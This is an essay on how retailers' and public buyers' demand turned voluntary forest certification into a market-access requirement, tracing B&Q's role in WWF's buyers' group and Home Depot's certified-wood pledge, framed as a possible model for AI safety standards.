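# How buyers' demand turned voluntary sustainability certification into a condition of sale, and whether it could do the same for AI safety standards

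## How certification works and who can demand it

Sustainability certification is written confirmation that a producer meets a published standard, such as one for logging a forest or catching fish. A private body sets the standard, producers volunteer to meet it, and an independent auditor inspects them and certifies those that do. Since the early 1990s, certification has spread from timber to fish, palm oil and soy. The schemes are voluntary, but some retailers, manufacturers and governments began to refuse uncertified goods, so certification became in practice a condition of sale for producers who depended on those buyers. Safety standards for artificial intelligence, meaning published rules for how developers test and secure their models, might gain force the same way if enough buyers of AI insisted on them. Whether that is plausible depends on how certification works, and timber is among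 the best documented cases.

Environmental groups and timber retailers set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after boycotts of tropical timber had achieved little and the 1992 Earth Summit had ended without a forest treaty (Bass and Guéneau 2005, *Global Forest Governance*). Its members sit in three chambers (economic, environmental and social), and governments cannot join. Forest owners and timber companies responded with their own schemes. The main ones are the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in North America and PEFC, which began in Europe and now endorses national schemes around the world, including SFI.

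### One plank, from forest to shop

For a pine bookshelf, certification starts in the forest, whose owner holds a forest management certificate. To get one, the owner hires an auditing firm, called a certification body. Its auditors visit the forest, read the management plans and compare what they find with the national version of FSC's principles. When Bass and Guéneau wrote, there were ten principles, with 56 more detailed criteria. FSC writes the rules and licenses the label but does not inspect forests itself. Another organisation, Assurance Services International, checks the certification bodies.

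The log then goes to a sawmill, which needs a different certificate, for chain of custody. The chain of custody is the audited record that follows certified material through each firm that handles it. The sawmill's auditor checks record-keeping and handling rather than forestry: whether the mill can tell certified wood from other wood, and whether its sales match its purchases. If the mill's certified logs yielded fifty cubic metres of planks, it may not sell eighty as certified. When the mill sells the certified planks, it writes an FSC claim on the invoice, and the next firm relies on that claim.

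The bookshelf maker, which also holds a chain-of-custody certificate, finishes the product and puts on the label. Only certified companies may do this, and which of FSC's three labels they use depends on what went into the product. According to *FSC®*, by the certification body DNV, "FSC 100%" means that all the wood came from certified forests. "FSC Mix" allows certified wood to be combined with recycled material and with uncertified wood from what FSC calls controlled sources, which the company has screened under a separate FSC standard. "FSC Recycled" covers reclaimed material.

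A retailer does not need a certificate to sell a finished, labelled bookshelf, and needs only a promotional licence to advertise it as FSC-certified. The haulier who drove the planks from the mill does not need a certificate either, because the system tracks legal ownership and a haulier never owns the load.

FSC's January 2021 chain-of-custody standard requires "an unbroken chain" of independently certified firms, covering every change of ownership from the forest until the product is finished and labeled or sold with an FSC claim for the last time. Suppose a timber merchant without a certificate buys the sawmill's planks and resells them to the bookshelf maker. The wood hasn't changed, but the merchant may keep ordinary planks in the same yard, and no auditor has compared its purchases with its sales, so nobody can tell whether it bought a hundred certified planks and sold three hundred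 as certified. FSC therefore bars the merchant from putting a claim on its invoice. Without that claim, the bookshelf maker has to treat the planks as uncertified, however well the owner managed the forest.

This rule gives the buyer at the end of the chain unusual influence over suppliers it doesn't have to deal with directly. If a retailer insists on labelled bookshelves, the bookshelf maker has to buy from a certified merchant, the merchant from a certified mill, and the mill from a certified forest, or the sale falls through.

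Auditors who check firms one at a time can miss cases where a seller records one quantity and its customer another. FSC tries to catch these through transaction verification, in which auditors collect sales records from trading partners and look for mismatches. According to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it used such investigations that year in several high-risk supply chains, and it was still working to keep Russian timber out of the system. It also launched FSC Trace, a platform for recording transactions from forest to shelf, but its members voted only to evaluate whether every certificate holder should have to use digital tracking. FSC's *Chain of Custody Certification* (2026), a draft revision of the standard, would make its tracking system compulsory only for firms that handle high-risk material. The claim on most certified wood therefore still depends on separate audits of each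 firm's records.

A certificate also covers particular products, not everything a company sells. The World Resources Institute's *Are Your Wood Products Really Certified?* (2011) notes that a firm can sell one certified product next to hundreds of uncertified ones and still promote itself as "certified". Its example is the guitar maker Gibson, then under US investigation over wood from Madagascar. Gibson held FSC certificates, but they covered certain woods in one line of guitars, not the Madagascan wood.

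### Who pays

Each owner along the chain pays for its own certificate. For the forest owner, Bass and Guéneau list the costs of the first evaluation, the changes in forest management needed to pass, and the annual audits. FSC also charges certificate holders an annual fee. Some of these costs are fixed, which favours large owners. To take invented figures, if an annual audit costs €5,000, an owner who sells 500 cubic metres a year pays €10 per cubic metre, while one who sells 50,000 pays €0.10. In 2005 most certificate holders were large companies or small tropical community groups with donor-funded certification, even though FSC had set up a special programme for small owners. That has changed somewhat since. In 2025 FSC counted 606 certificates for small or lightly managed forests, up 21% in a year.

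The retailer at the end of the supply chain pays for these audits only if its suppliers can raise their prices. Bass and Guéneau thought that producers usually gained access to a market, and higher prices only in some areas. They also worried that auditors might not stay neutral when the firms they audit pay them, a concern that applies to nearly every scheme of this kind. FSC addresses this in part through Assurance Services International, which checks the certification bodies, but the audited firms still pay their auditors.

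### How a voluntary standard becomes a condition of sale

Any forest owner can withdraw from a certification scheme. The government of the German state of Hesse withdrew more than 340,000 hectares of state forest. *Sustainable forestry*, a page from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, gives this as the main reason the share of German forest under the stricter certificates fell by almost four percentage points in 2024.

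The prospect of losing customers can keep an owner in a certification scheme. Suppose a sawmill sells 40% of its planks to one retail chain, and the chain announces that from next year it will take only certified wood. B&Q, the British home-improvement chain, has a policy close to this: it aims to buy only wood and paper that either has FSC or PEFC certification with full chain of custody or comes from a proven recycled source. The mill can still refuse without being fined, but it has to weigh the price of a certificate against losing 40% of its sales. If other customers won't take those planks at a similar price, it has little real choice. The certificate has become a market-access requirement, a condition that a seller must meet to reach a set of buyers, whether or not any law demands it. The pressure on the seller depends on how much those buyers purchase and how easily the seller can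 find others.

A government regulation, by contrast, binds everyone in the territory, and the penalty is a fine or a ban. It has limited reach over foreign producers, which is partly why forest certification exists. Ha (2012), in *Literature Review on Voluntary Social and Environmental Standards and Governance*, summarises the sociologist Tim Bartley's account of how Austria tried to restrict imports of unsustainable timber. Exporting countries threatened to challenge the measure under world trade rules, and the Austrian government instead gave the money it would have spent on enforcement to the new FSC. A shop that refuses to stock the same timber faces no such challenge. The political scientist Benjamin Cashore later named systems of this kind "non-state market-driven governance" and identified five features of them.

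Unlike a shared standard, a company's own code of conduct is written by the company, which can change it alone and applies it only to its own suppliers. Ha's examples include Starbucks' standard for coffee and Tesco's Nurture scheme for produce. A supplier to five retailers might face five codes and five inspections. With a shared standard, one certificate satisfies every buyer who accepts it, so the certificate becomes more valuable to the supplier as more buyers ask for it. No single buyer can quietly relax a shared standard when supplies run short, although it can stop asking for the certificate. Certification also varies by who does the checking. A firm may vouch for itself (first-party certification), its customer may inspect it (second-party), or an outside body may do so (third-party). FSC and PEFC both use third-party certification.

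Private standards and law can overlap. A company in the European Union can now use a PEFC certification scheme to show that it meets the sustainability rules of the Renewable Energy Directive, because the European Commission has recognised the scheme for that purpose, according to PEFC's *Annual Review* (2026). The state imposes the obligation, and the private certificate is one way to prove compliance.

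### Three kinds of buyer

Somebody has to do the insisting, and there are three candidates.

Shoppers are the obvious source of demand for certification, and the label is meant for them. If their demand drove certification, labelled bookshelves should sell better than identical unlabelled ones, or at a higher price, and retailers would stock them for that reason.

Companies that buy from other companies, such as retailers, furniture makers, builders and publishers, can also demand certification. They can write it into a purchase contract whether or not the final customer looks for a label. Ha reports that Bill Vorley and colleagues distinguish standards aimed at consumers from standards that businesses use to choose suppliers. They think most standards for a single commodity depend for their success on traders, manufacturers and retailers rather than consumers. In construction, for example,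 a building can earn credits for certified wood under LEED, a widely used green-building rating, and the latest version extends this to PEFC wood. A developer who wants the rating therefore has a reason to ask for the certificate, even though nobody will see a label on a roof beam.

The third candidate is the public purchaser, a government, region or city that buys timber, paper and furniture with public money. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany decided in 2001 to buy only FSC-certified timber, and French cities such as Lille and Rennes adopted policies that favoured certified or locally logged wood. In these cases the government acts as a customer, through its tenders, and leaves everyone else free to buy what they like.

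Certificate counts don't show who is demanding certification. FSC has 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates and 1,678 for forest management, about forty to one, and most of the firms with chain-of-custody certificates sell to other firms. PEFC's 13,977 chain-of-custody certificates cover more than 33,000 companies, as the trade outlet Wood Central reported in *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified*. These figures suggest demand from business, but they would look the same if all the demand came from shoppers, because every owner between the forest and the label needs a certificate. Identifying the source of demand requires evidence on prices, contracts and tenders.

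### How much forest is certified

Adding the FSC and PEFC totals together would count some forest twice, because some owners hold both certificates, presumably so that they can sell to buyers who ask for either. About 95 million hectares had both in mid-2020, according to the latest available joint estimate (PEFC, 2021). The shares below use a world forest area of 4.14 billion hectares, from the latest assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2025).

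| Count | Million hectares | Share of world's forests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FSC, 2025 | 171.4 | 4.1% |
| PEFC, December 2025 (includes SFI) | 296.0 | 7.1% |
| FSC and PEFC added together | 467.4 | 11.3% (too high) |
| FAO, all schemes, 2024 | 397 | 9.6% |

The best single estimate is that a little under a tenth of the world's forest is certified. FAO's *Indicator 15.2.1* gives 397 million certified hectares for 2024, the latest year in the UN series. FAO does not explain there how it treats land with two certificates, but its total is roughly 60 million hectares below the sum of the FSC and PEFC figures for that year. That is about the gap one would expect if it counts such land once. A chart by the textile-industry group Textile Exchange, *Forest programs in 2024 (million hectares) and share of total forest area*, gives a similar share for land under either scheme or both, at around 9.6%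 in 2023 and slightly more in 2024. For the end of 2025, subtracting an overlap of 60 to 95 million hectares from the combined FSC and PEFC total leaves 9% to 10% of the world's forest.

Certified forest area fell by 56 million hectares between 2022 and 2023, mainly because certificates in Europe were suspended over armed conflict, FAO reports. In 2024, 78% of the certified area was in Northern America and Europe. Tropical forests, whose destruction prompted the boycotts, make up only about 8% of FSC's area.

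Certifying a forest does not automatically make the goods from it certified. According to PEFC (2026), North America has 54% of the scheme's certified forest but 3% of its chain-of-custody certificates, while Europe has 28% of the forest and 80% of the certificates. SFI runs its own chain-of-custody certification, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a good deal of wood from certified forests probably reaches its buyer with no claim on the invoice, because nobody along the way asked for one.

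## WWF's buyers' group and B&Q, 1991 to 1999

Around 1990 a journalist asked Bill Whiting, marketing director of the British home-improvement chain B&Q, how much tropical timber the company used and what kinds. Whiting didn't know, and *The DIY approach to going green* (Trapp, 1993) reports that a week of research gave him only half the answer. B&Q went on to help set up FSC and join the first buyers' group, a set of companies that jointly promised that by a fixed date they would buy only wood that met a standard. By the end of the decade B&Q claimed that virtually all its timber was independently certified.

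About a year after the journalist's question, B&Q hired an environmental consultant, Alan Knight, and gave him an annual budget of £500,000 (The Independent, *B&Q goes to root of its problems*, 1995). Knight found that B&Q bought wood from 50 tree species through 115 suppliers in 45 countries, and that 90% of the suppliers did not know where their timber came from. B&Q judged only 8% of them to have a good environmental record. Its products nevertheless carried more than 25 different labels claiming that the wood came from soundly managed forests. Knight (2002) wrote in *Selling wood, not forests* that the labels gave customers no such assurance.

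Most environmental groups were telling retailers to stop selling tropical timber altogether. Knight went to Borneo to look for himself. He came back thinking that the campaigners were often right about the logging but that a boycott was the wrong remedy, because poor countries that couldn't sell their timber would exploit the forest for something else. He also decided that B&Q had neither the expertise nor the time to inspect the world's forests itself and, as he told the sustainability organisation Preferred by Nature in a later interview, "who would believe us anyway?" B&Q was part of the timber trade, so it needed an outside body to set the standard and check the forests.

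### Pickets and a pledge

In the spring of 1991 local Rainforest Action Groups began staging mock chainsaw massacres outside do-it-yourself (DIY) and furniture shops, with protesters dressed as loggers. On one November weekend Friends of the Earth groups held more than 100 demonstrations, 25 to 30 of them outside B&Q stores. On 11 December Friends of the Earth announced that its protests had prompted B&Q and two rivals, Texas Homecare and Homebase, to commit to stop selling environmentally damaging rainforest timber. Murphy gives the fullest account of the protests in *Partners in Time*, a 1999 study he wrote with Jem Bendell for a United Nations research institute.

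B&Q made its pledge before the November protests, so they can't have prompted it, though the earlier pickets may have. *B&Quit!* (Rickman 1991), an article in the autumn-equinox issue of an activist newsletter, was already attacking the company's promise to stop selling unsustainable timber from 1995. Rickman called the date arbitrary and suspected that B&Q liked it because it was far off. Whiting told Trapp that the company had started its programme around 1990 because it would be good for business. Knight told TTJ, a timber trade journal, that the motive was "management risk" and not consumer demand, because bad publicity would hurt B&Q but depending on unsustainable supplies would hurt it more. Both the campaigners and the company had reason to claim the credit. Most likely, B&Q was already asking where its wood came from, and the pickets gave it a reason to set a public date.

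The 1995 target came from the conservation charity WWF, which in 1989 had called for the world's timber trade to be sustainable by then. WWF had lost patience with negotiations between governments, and in December 1991 its British arm held a seminar for companies, "Forests Are Your Business". Ten companies then committed to the target and launched the 1995 Group.

### What members had to do

Companies that joined promised that by 1995 they would buy and sell only wood from well-managed forests. Each gave WWF a written plan for getting there and reported its progress every six months. Bendell (2015) recalled that WWF-UK took him on after he finished his undergraduate dissertation in early 1995, to create a standardised system for auditing members' supply chains and reporting the results. Until then members presumably reported in their own ways. Bendell also co-wrote the fullest account of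 the group, so one of its two authors had worked for the group's organiser.

The promise to WWF covered what a member bought, so each member had to pass the demand on to its suppliers. B&Q did this in stages:

1. In 1990 it asked its timber suppliers to identify all their sources, as Judge, in *From Forest To Furniture*, a set of slides by a Kingfisher quality controller, records. (Kingfisher is B&Q's parent company.)
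2. It sent a 40-page questionnaire to all 450 of its suppliers, including those who sold it paint or tools. It graded the answers and sent each supplier a summary of the problems to fix, according to BuildingGreen's *Britain's Green Building Materials Retailer* (1994).
3. Knight or an outside consultancy visited about one supplier in five, mainly the larger ones and those with conspicuous environmental problems.
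4. By 1993 B&Q could name the source of virtually all its timber.
5. In 1995 it announced that all its timber must be FSC-certified by 1999.

The last step was impossible in 1991 because FSC did not exist yet. Members had promised to buy from "well-managed" forests without an agreed definition of one or any way to prove where their timber had grown. They soon saw the problem, and FSC launched in 1993 after 18 months of preparation, with money and practical help from WWF and B&Q among others. Knight sat on its first interim board. Even at the end of 1997, certified forests covered only 5.5 million hectares worldwide, so there was little certified timber to buy.

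Many members missed the 1995 target, though a significant number had bought some certified timber and could say where most of their wood came from. WWF responded by setting a new target for members to buy only from certified forests by 2000, and the group became the 95+ Group. B&Q said that by 1995 all its sources were well managed. That must have been B&Q's own judgement for most of its stock, since Knight wrote in TTJ that certified products were rare then and the company had no choice but to wait.

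It is unclear how many suppliers B&Q dropped. Knight described the work as "effectively rebuilding our entire supply base" but gave no number. In a late 2001 speech reported by TTJ, he said buyers were turning down good suppliers for lack of a certificate, and listed this among the risks of certification. A supplier working towards a certificate could keep selling to B&Q, as Scancom did with hardwood garden furniture from Vietnam while it ran a programme to bring its sources up to standard.

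The group grew steadily, according to Murphy and, for 2001, TTJ:

| Date | Members | Share of UK wood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1991 | 10 | no figure |
| End of 1995 | 47 | members accounted for about a quarter of consumption |
| Late 1997 | over 80 | no figure |
| Late 2001 | over 100 | 20% of timber sold came from FSC-certified forests |

In the table, the 1995 share covers everything that members consumed, certified or not. The 2001 share covers certified forests only, but includes wood sold by companies outside the group.

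### Why suppliers went along

A furniture maker that disliked B&Q's questionnaire, or lost B&Q's business over a missing certificate, had few comparable customers to turn to, because the other large DIY chains made much the same request. B&Q was the largest DIY chain in Britain. Homebase had been a founder member of the group, and Focus Wickes, the second-largest DIY and gardening retailer, also belonged to it. When TTJ compared the three chains in the early 2000s, all of them used FSC as their label for customers. Homebase said that 70% of its wood products came from FSC forests. Focus Wickes required proof that timber came from known, well-managed sources, preferably in the form of FSC certificates.

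The shared deadline also helped the retailers, because a chain acting alone would have had to worry that rivals would keep selling cheaper wood without checking its source. Knight's figures suggest the price difference would have been small. He told The Independent that the policy cost 10p on a door selling for £50 to £75, at most 0.2% of the price, because raw timber is a minor part of what a customer pays for. He didn't say who paid the 10p. The deadline was weakened when it moved, since any supplier who had ignored the 1995 date could see that little had happened to the members who missed it.

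In a 2002 article, Knight explained why B&Q insisted on one scheme, FSC. He wanted a single label because customers, B&Q's buyers and its suppliers' buyers lacked the time or skill to compare several. He thought FSC's forestry and auditing standards were high enough to cover whatever customers might expect B&Q to care about. Environmental groups also supported FSC, and customers trusted their judgement. Knight accepted that the decision narrowed B&Q's choice of products, and called it "hard commercial reality" rather than sentiment.

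He also criticised FSC. Its labelling rules at the time excluded products with a high recycled wood content, so B&Q had to remove the FSC label from some goods. He complained that certifiers thought about forests rather than the products shops sell. He argued against merging FSC with its rival PEFC, because two competing bodies might pay more attention to retailers than one would. He expected FSC to become the label for products that the public cared about, and PEFC to serve less sensitive markets.

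Knight's doubts went further in the TTJ article, from the spring of 2002. Once B&Q could fill most of its range with FSC wood, it could easily avoid every uncertified forest. He asked whether avoiding them removed the owners' incentive to improve and left them to sell to buyers who did not care. He thought a responsible retailer might do more good by buying from some of the poorer forests under strict conditions. The worry applies beyond B&Q, because a buyers' group can work perfectly for its members and still leave the worst producers unchanged.

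### British forests and the state as owner

B&Q's demand affected forests in many countries, but its effect is easiest to measure in Britain. By late 2002 the UK had 1,060,927 hectares of certified forest, which accounted for over 40% of the country's forest and over 60% of its timber production, according to Garforth and Thornber's *The Impacts of Certification on UK Forests* (2002).

The Forestry Commission, the government body responsible for Britain's public forests, accounts for about three quarters of the 2002 total. It had all 800,000 hectares of those forests certified in 1999. Its director-general, David Bills, said that the national standard it used, the UK Woodland Assurance Standard, had followed representations by the 95+ Group. Garforth and Thornber found that Forest Enterprise, the agency that ran the forests, wanted to show leadership and win political support for forestry,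 and also feared that large buyers of certified wood would otherwise turn to imports. Commercial pressure was therefore only part of the explanation, and a private owner with no use for political goodwill might have decided differently.

Once so much state timber had certificates, large private owners found it harder to do without them. Garforth and Thornber summed up the buyers' message as "certify or we'll buy from elsewhere". Owners got no premium for certified wood, although buyers often paid less for uncertified wood, and certification typically raised owners' or managers' costs by 5% to 20%. The pressure on owners depended on who bought their wood. Few British paper or board mills would still take uncertified wood, so the owner of a mature conifer plantation in Scotland would have had trouble selling without a certificate. But the owner of a mixed hardwood estate in Cornwall could sell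 most of the timber to local sawmills on quality alone. Some small owners were considering certification only to sell their cheapest wood, the thin stems used for pulp and chips.

The changes in the forests were less impressive. Most certificate holders first told Garforth and Thornber that certification had made little or no difference on the ground. On closer questioning they described better safety, tighter supervision of contractors and more attention to conservation sites, but most of the changes concerned plans, records and procedures. Forest Enterprise staff, however, said certification had brought five years' worth of change in one. The study drew on 28 interviews at 15 organisations, plus six questionnaires and the auditors' reports. Garforth and Thornber did it for the support unit of the standard they were studying, and they sampled only owners who had chosen to certify, so it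 can't show why others stayed out.

Retail demand was weaker than these figures suggest. Bills, who spoke for the country's largest certified forest owner, told the group's tenth-anniversary meeting in late 2001 that more than 70% of British timber was certified, but less than 10% reached the final user with a certification claim. He asked the members to keep their side of the bargain by showing a preference for certified timber.

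The evidence for imports is thin. If British forests supplied just under a fifth of the country's timber in 2001, as they did in 2019 according to WWF, and 60% to 70% of that was certified, home-grown wood could make up as much as 12 to 14 of the 20 percentage points in the table. By this rough estimate, certified imports could account for as little as 6 to 8 points. Francis Sullivan, WWF-UK's director of programmes, told the same meeting that Britain was still importing "far too much illegal timber".

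The certified share of British woodland has barely changed since then. FSC UK (2025) puts it at 44%, or about 1.44 million of 3.28 million hectares. The certified area has grown by roughly a third since 2002, but the estimated total has grown too. Most owners with a strong reason to certify seem to have certified within about three years of the state doing so.

### What B&Q claimed and what it reached

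According to Judge's slides, B&Q announced in 1995 that all its timber must be FSC-certified by 1999. The slides describe the 1999 result more loosely, as "virtually all timber is now independently certified". In a speech in late 2001, Knight said that 70% of the relevant stock had FSC certification, 20% came under the Finnish national scheme, and 10% was "work in progress". His 2002 article raises the FSC share to 75% without lowering the others, so the shares add up to 105%. By either figure, B&Q was still short of its FSC target two years after the deadline, though it had made considerable progress since the time when it didn't know where its wood came from.

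A B&Q employee announced in TTJ that in February 2011 the company had become the first British retailer to source its entire timber range from proven well-managed forests or recycled material. Yet B&Q's *Responsibly sourced wood & paper* gives 2025 as the target date for reaching 100%. The later target also covers paper and other wood-based materials, which may explain the difference. All these totals come from B&Q's own staff, and newspapers and trade journals mostly repeated them.

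Kingfisher did not recognise PEFC in 2002, but by 2011 B&Q held chain-of-custody certificates under both FSC and PEFC, and it now accepts either. This gives its suppliers more choice but abandons the single label that Knight had insisted on.

### The group's successors

WWF copied the British model abroad. By late 2001 it had buyers' groups in 19 countries with 800 members, and the American chains Home Depot and Lowe's later joined. In Britain it relaunched the 95+ Group as the WWF-UK Forest and Trade Network after an independent review recommended stronger and clearer commitments. Members had to recommit to phasing out illegal timber, draw up action plans and offer more certified wood. TTJ described these terms as tougher, but on paper they were weaker than those of 1991, when members had promised to phase out all wood that was not from well-managed forests within four years.

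The network had run short of certified wood from the forests WWF cared about most, the same ones the 1991 pickets had been about. WWF's *Celebrating 20 Years of Responsible Forestry and Trade* says that by 2002 demand had outgrown FSC supply, and that poverty, corruption and unclear land title made certification very hard in the Congo Basin, the Amazon and Borneo. B&Q did find a certified source for its tropical plywood. From September 2009 all of it was FSC-certified and came from the Brazilian state of Acre, where WWF had been helping local communities to certify their forests. According to TTJ's *DIY sustainable sourcing*, those communities quadrupled their income from the forest.

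The network's weakest point was how it dealt with members who broke their promises. *Pandering to the Loggers*, a report by the campaign group Global Witness, examined three paying members, including the British builders' merchant Jewson, which was still trading in illegally sourced timber ten years after joining. Global Witness argued that WWF was lending its panda brand to companies that had not earned it. There had been a similar problem from the start, since a group that wants to grow has little reason to expel members.

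B&Q left WWF's international Global Forest and Trade Network (GFTN) in December 2011. WWF's statement, published by Insight DIY as *B&Q completes GFTN journey* (2011), presented this as the end of a successful project. WWF now runs a corporate programme called Forests Forward. Its *Forests Forward Impact Report* (2025) says that 75% of the tropical forest whose management the programme's partners are improving already has FSC certification.

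### WWF's scorecards

In 2014 WWF-UK began a campaign to make the whole British timber market sustainable by 2020. To measure progress, it graded companies from zero to three "trees" in 2015, 2017 and 2019. It based the grades on each company's published buying policy, its reports and the share of certified or recycled material it claimed, which had to be at least 70% for three trees. WWF did not inspect warehouses, and a company that bought well but published nothing would score badly.

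WWF-UK's *Timber scorecard 2017* (2017) gave half of the 128 companies two or three trees and 23% none. In WWF-UK's *Timber Scorecard 2019* (2019), 55% of 122 companies were in the top two grades, but the share with no trees had risen to 34%. WWF had tightened the criteria in between, so a company could drop a grade without doing any worse. Almost half of the companies published no up-to-date figures, and 70% had set no date for buying only sustainable timber.

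Kingfisher, including B&Q, and Homebase both scored three trees in 2019. Amazon and Wayfair, which WWF graded for the first time that year, scored none. Those two scores reflect what the companies published and may understate what they did, but suppliers could now reach British customers through online sellers, which were not among the few chains picketed in 1991.

WWF concluded that the market would miss the 2020 target. It said that the businesses that planned to act were already doing so, and that the gap between them and the rest was widening. It asked the British government for a law requiring all companies to check their supply chains.

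## Home Depot, store protests and the rival American label, 1997 to 2003

In May 1997 Home Depot, the largest home-improvement chain in the United States, told environmental groups that it had stopped selling redwood from old-growth forests, which nobody has ever logged. Rainforest Action Network (RAN), a campaign group in San Francisco, thought the company was moving too slowly and wanted it to stop selling old-growth wood of every kind, including Amazon mahogany, North American cedar and lauan, a Southeast Asian hardwood used in cheap doors and plywood.

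Rainforest Action Network (RAN) and its allies began a national campaign on 14 October 1998, according to a chronology in the Global Nonviolent Action Database. They protested at 75 of Home Depot's 713 stores that day. In New York, three protesters locked themselves to the merchandise. In Rohnert Park, California, others led "rain forest tours" of the aisles and used the store intercom to announce where the old-growth products were. In March 1999, protesters in another store chained themselves to the shelves by their necks for five hours. RAN counts more than 600 demonstrations during the campaign, and more than 250,000 letters, faxes, emails and calls to the company.

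Two shareholders, the investment firm Trillium Asset Management and the As You Sow Foundation, also filed a resolution asking Home Depot to phase out old-growth wood. It won 11% of the vote at the annual meeting in May 1999. (The chronology reports the vote as nine to one in favour, which looks like the same result reversed.) Management replied that it did not want "arbitrary deadlines" and feared losing business to rivals that still sold old-growth wood.

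Three months later, on 26 August 1999, Home Depot's chief executive, Arthur Blank, set a deadline. According to the activist site Sprawl-Busters, he said the decision was not a response to any extreme group. Some evidence supports him, because the company had run an environmental department since 1992 and had already joined a business group that promoted certified wood. But it had rejected a deadline in May and accepted one in August, and the campaign is the most obvious reason for the change. The evidence that protesters influenced the company is stronger for Home Depot than for B&Q, which made its pledge before the largest demonstrations.

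### What Home Depot promised

Blank promised that Home Depot would stop selling wood from "endangered areas", such as some lauan, redwood and cedar goods, by the end of 2002, and that it would favour "certified" wood. He did not say what made an area endangered or how strong the preference would be. BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999) called the commitment "somewhat vague" and noted that the official statement did not name FSC. The statement did mention chain-of-custody tracking and social criteria. David Ford, president of the Certified Forest Products Council, the business group that Home Depot had joined, said that only FSC offered both.

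The Certified Forest Products Council described Home Depot's policy in slides from October 1999. The company would buy certified wood "wherever possible", with certification from "FSC or equivalent", and would stop buying from endangered regions by 2002. It would also promote the efficient use of wood and support alternatives to it.

In April 2000 Annette Verschuren, president of Home Depot Canada, defended the policy before the Canadian House of Commons' Standing Committee on Natural Resources and Government Operations (*Evidence*, 2000). The company had promised to prefer certified wood rather than ban uncertified wood because there was only enough certified lumber to supply 50 of its 950 stores. If it dropped everything else, she said, "We would be out of business." She thought the change might take five or ten years.

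Verschuren said Home Depot favoured FSC partly because it was opening stores in Chile and Argentina and could not keep track of a different standard in each country. She also said that FSC was the only scheme that did not audit itself. The committee's chairman told her that she was the first witness to ask for a single certification system. He objected that Home Depot was using its purchasing power to impose its will over the heads of governments and trade associations, and that no Canadian industry then used the scheme it had chosen.

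### Why its competitors followed

Other companies made similar promises within months, starting with HomeBase and Wickes Lumber, American chains unconnected with the British members of WWF's group. Two large housebuilders, Centex and Kaufman & Broad, had followed by the end of March 2000. *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2003) cites a headline in a foresters' newsletter crediting the builders' announcements with heading off nationwide protests.

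Lowe's, the second-largest chain, published its policy on 8 August 2000. Unlike Home Depot's, it said outright that FSC would have preference over other schemes, according to BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies* (2000). Lowe's also aimed to identify ancient forests and stop buying from them. Ford reported that seven of the twelve largest chains had stated a preference for certified wood by December 2000. Those seven sold about half of the lumber sold by American home centres and lumber yards.

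Estimates at the time put Home Depot's share of the world's lumber sales at close to 10%, and the company called itself the largest buyer in the world. The 10% figure probably overstates its hold on suppliers. Home Depot's *Wood Purchasing Policy* (2022) puts its share at under 1% of all the wood cut worldwide. The two figures are two decades apart, and only the second includes wood cut for fuel and paper. In the United States, the company had 12% of the home-improvement market in 2004.

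Its effect on rival retailers did not depend on that share. Home Depot had told its shareholders in May 1999 that a deadline would send customers to competitors. Once the market leader had accepted a deadline, Lowe's had less reason to fear losing customers by setting its own. RAN could also repeat its campaign against any chain that held out. The promise was easy to copy, because a company that prefers certified wood "wherever possible" can buy as little of it as it finds convenient.

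### What had changed by January 2003

In early January 2003, just after the deadline, Home Depot reported its progress to environmental and government groups. The number of suppliers selling it FSC-certified products had risen from five in 1999 to 40 in 2002, and its purchases of those products from $20 million a year to more than $200 million. It had cut purchases of Indonesian lauan by 70%, and nearly all its cedar now came from forests that had grown back after earlier logging. The Los Angeles Times' *Home Depot Adopts Wood-Buying Policy* reported that the company also promised to buy only from suppliers committed to environmentally friendly logging, and put its wood sales at about $5 billion a year.

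A tenfold rise in three years is impressive, but $200 million is only about 4% of $5 billion, or slightly more after allowing for the retailer's mark-up. That is far below the 70% that B&Q had reported.

Ron Jarvis, Home Depot's vice-president in charge of lumber, told a conference in 2002 that after the announcement suppliers brought in whatever certified goods they had, and that six months later the stores were left with dusty products nobody wanted. He told his buyers to stop looking for certified wood and instead get the company's best-selling products certified. That was harder, because 87% of Home Depot's wood came from the United States, where FSC forests supplied an estimated 3% of the available wood.

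Home Depot had more success abroad. Trillium Asset Management's *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy* (2004) credits it with brokering six months of talks between Chilean logging companies and American environmental groups. The loggers agreed to stop logging native forests and to certify their plantations to FSC's standard. Pressure from Home Depot and other buyers also helped secure an agreement to protect nearly four million acres of coastal rainforest in British Columbia. Trillium had co-filed the 1999 resolution and met Home Depot's managers every year, so it had an interest in showing that the pledge had worked. It still reported that scarce supply and very limited consumer demand were holding back sales of FSC wood.

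RAN praised the 2003 report but said that Home Depot had not yet caused a broad shift in the industry. Home Depot's later account supports this. In its 2022 policy, the company described the changes to its supply chain as "minor" and said that the proportions of wood it bought from each country stayed about the same from 1999 to 2020.

### The meaning of "endangered"

*Home Depot* (2022), by the environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), argued that the company's central promise was meaningless because it had never defined an endangered forest. Home Depot's *Sustainable Forestry FAQs* replies that "there is limited scientific consensus" on which forest regions are endangered. The company adds that it tracks nearly all its wood products and has moved purchases from sensitive areas to less controversial ones. NRDC asked how the company could be applying the term without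 a definition.

The criticism is a fair description of the published policy but understates what Home Depot did. According to Trillium, in 2004 Home Depot refused wood from 40 tree species on a conservation list unless the supplier had a legal export permit, and refused uncertified wood from the ten forest regions that WWF considered most vulnerable. Trillium added that environmental groups had struggled for years to agree on maps of other endangered forests, so the lack of consensus was real. Home Depot could still have published its working definition so that others could check its purchases.

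Some parts of the policy became more precise. In 2017 the company said it would accept wood from the Amazon and Congo basins only with FSC certification, and it later added Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. The rule required little change, since less than 1% of its wood products came from the Amazon and Congo at the time, according to Wood Business' *The Home Depot strengthens forestry protection* (2017). For North America, which supplies about 86% of its wood, it kept a preference for certified wood "wherever feasible". NRDC's main complaint concerned Canada's northern forests, where this weaker rule applies.

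### The industry's own label

American timber companies already had an alternative to FSC. Their trade association, the American Forest & Paper Association, had introduced SFI in 1994. At first it was a short list of principles with suggested performance measures, and companies reported their own compliance. Every member of the association had to enrol.

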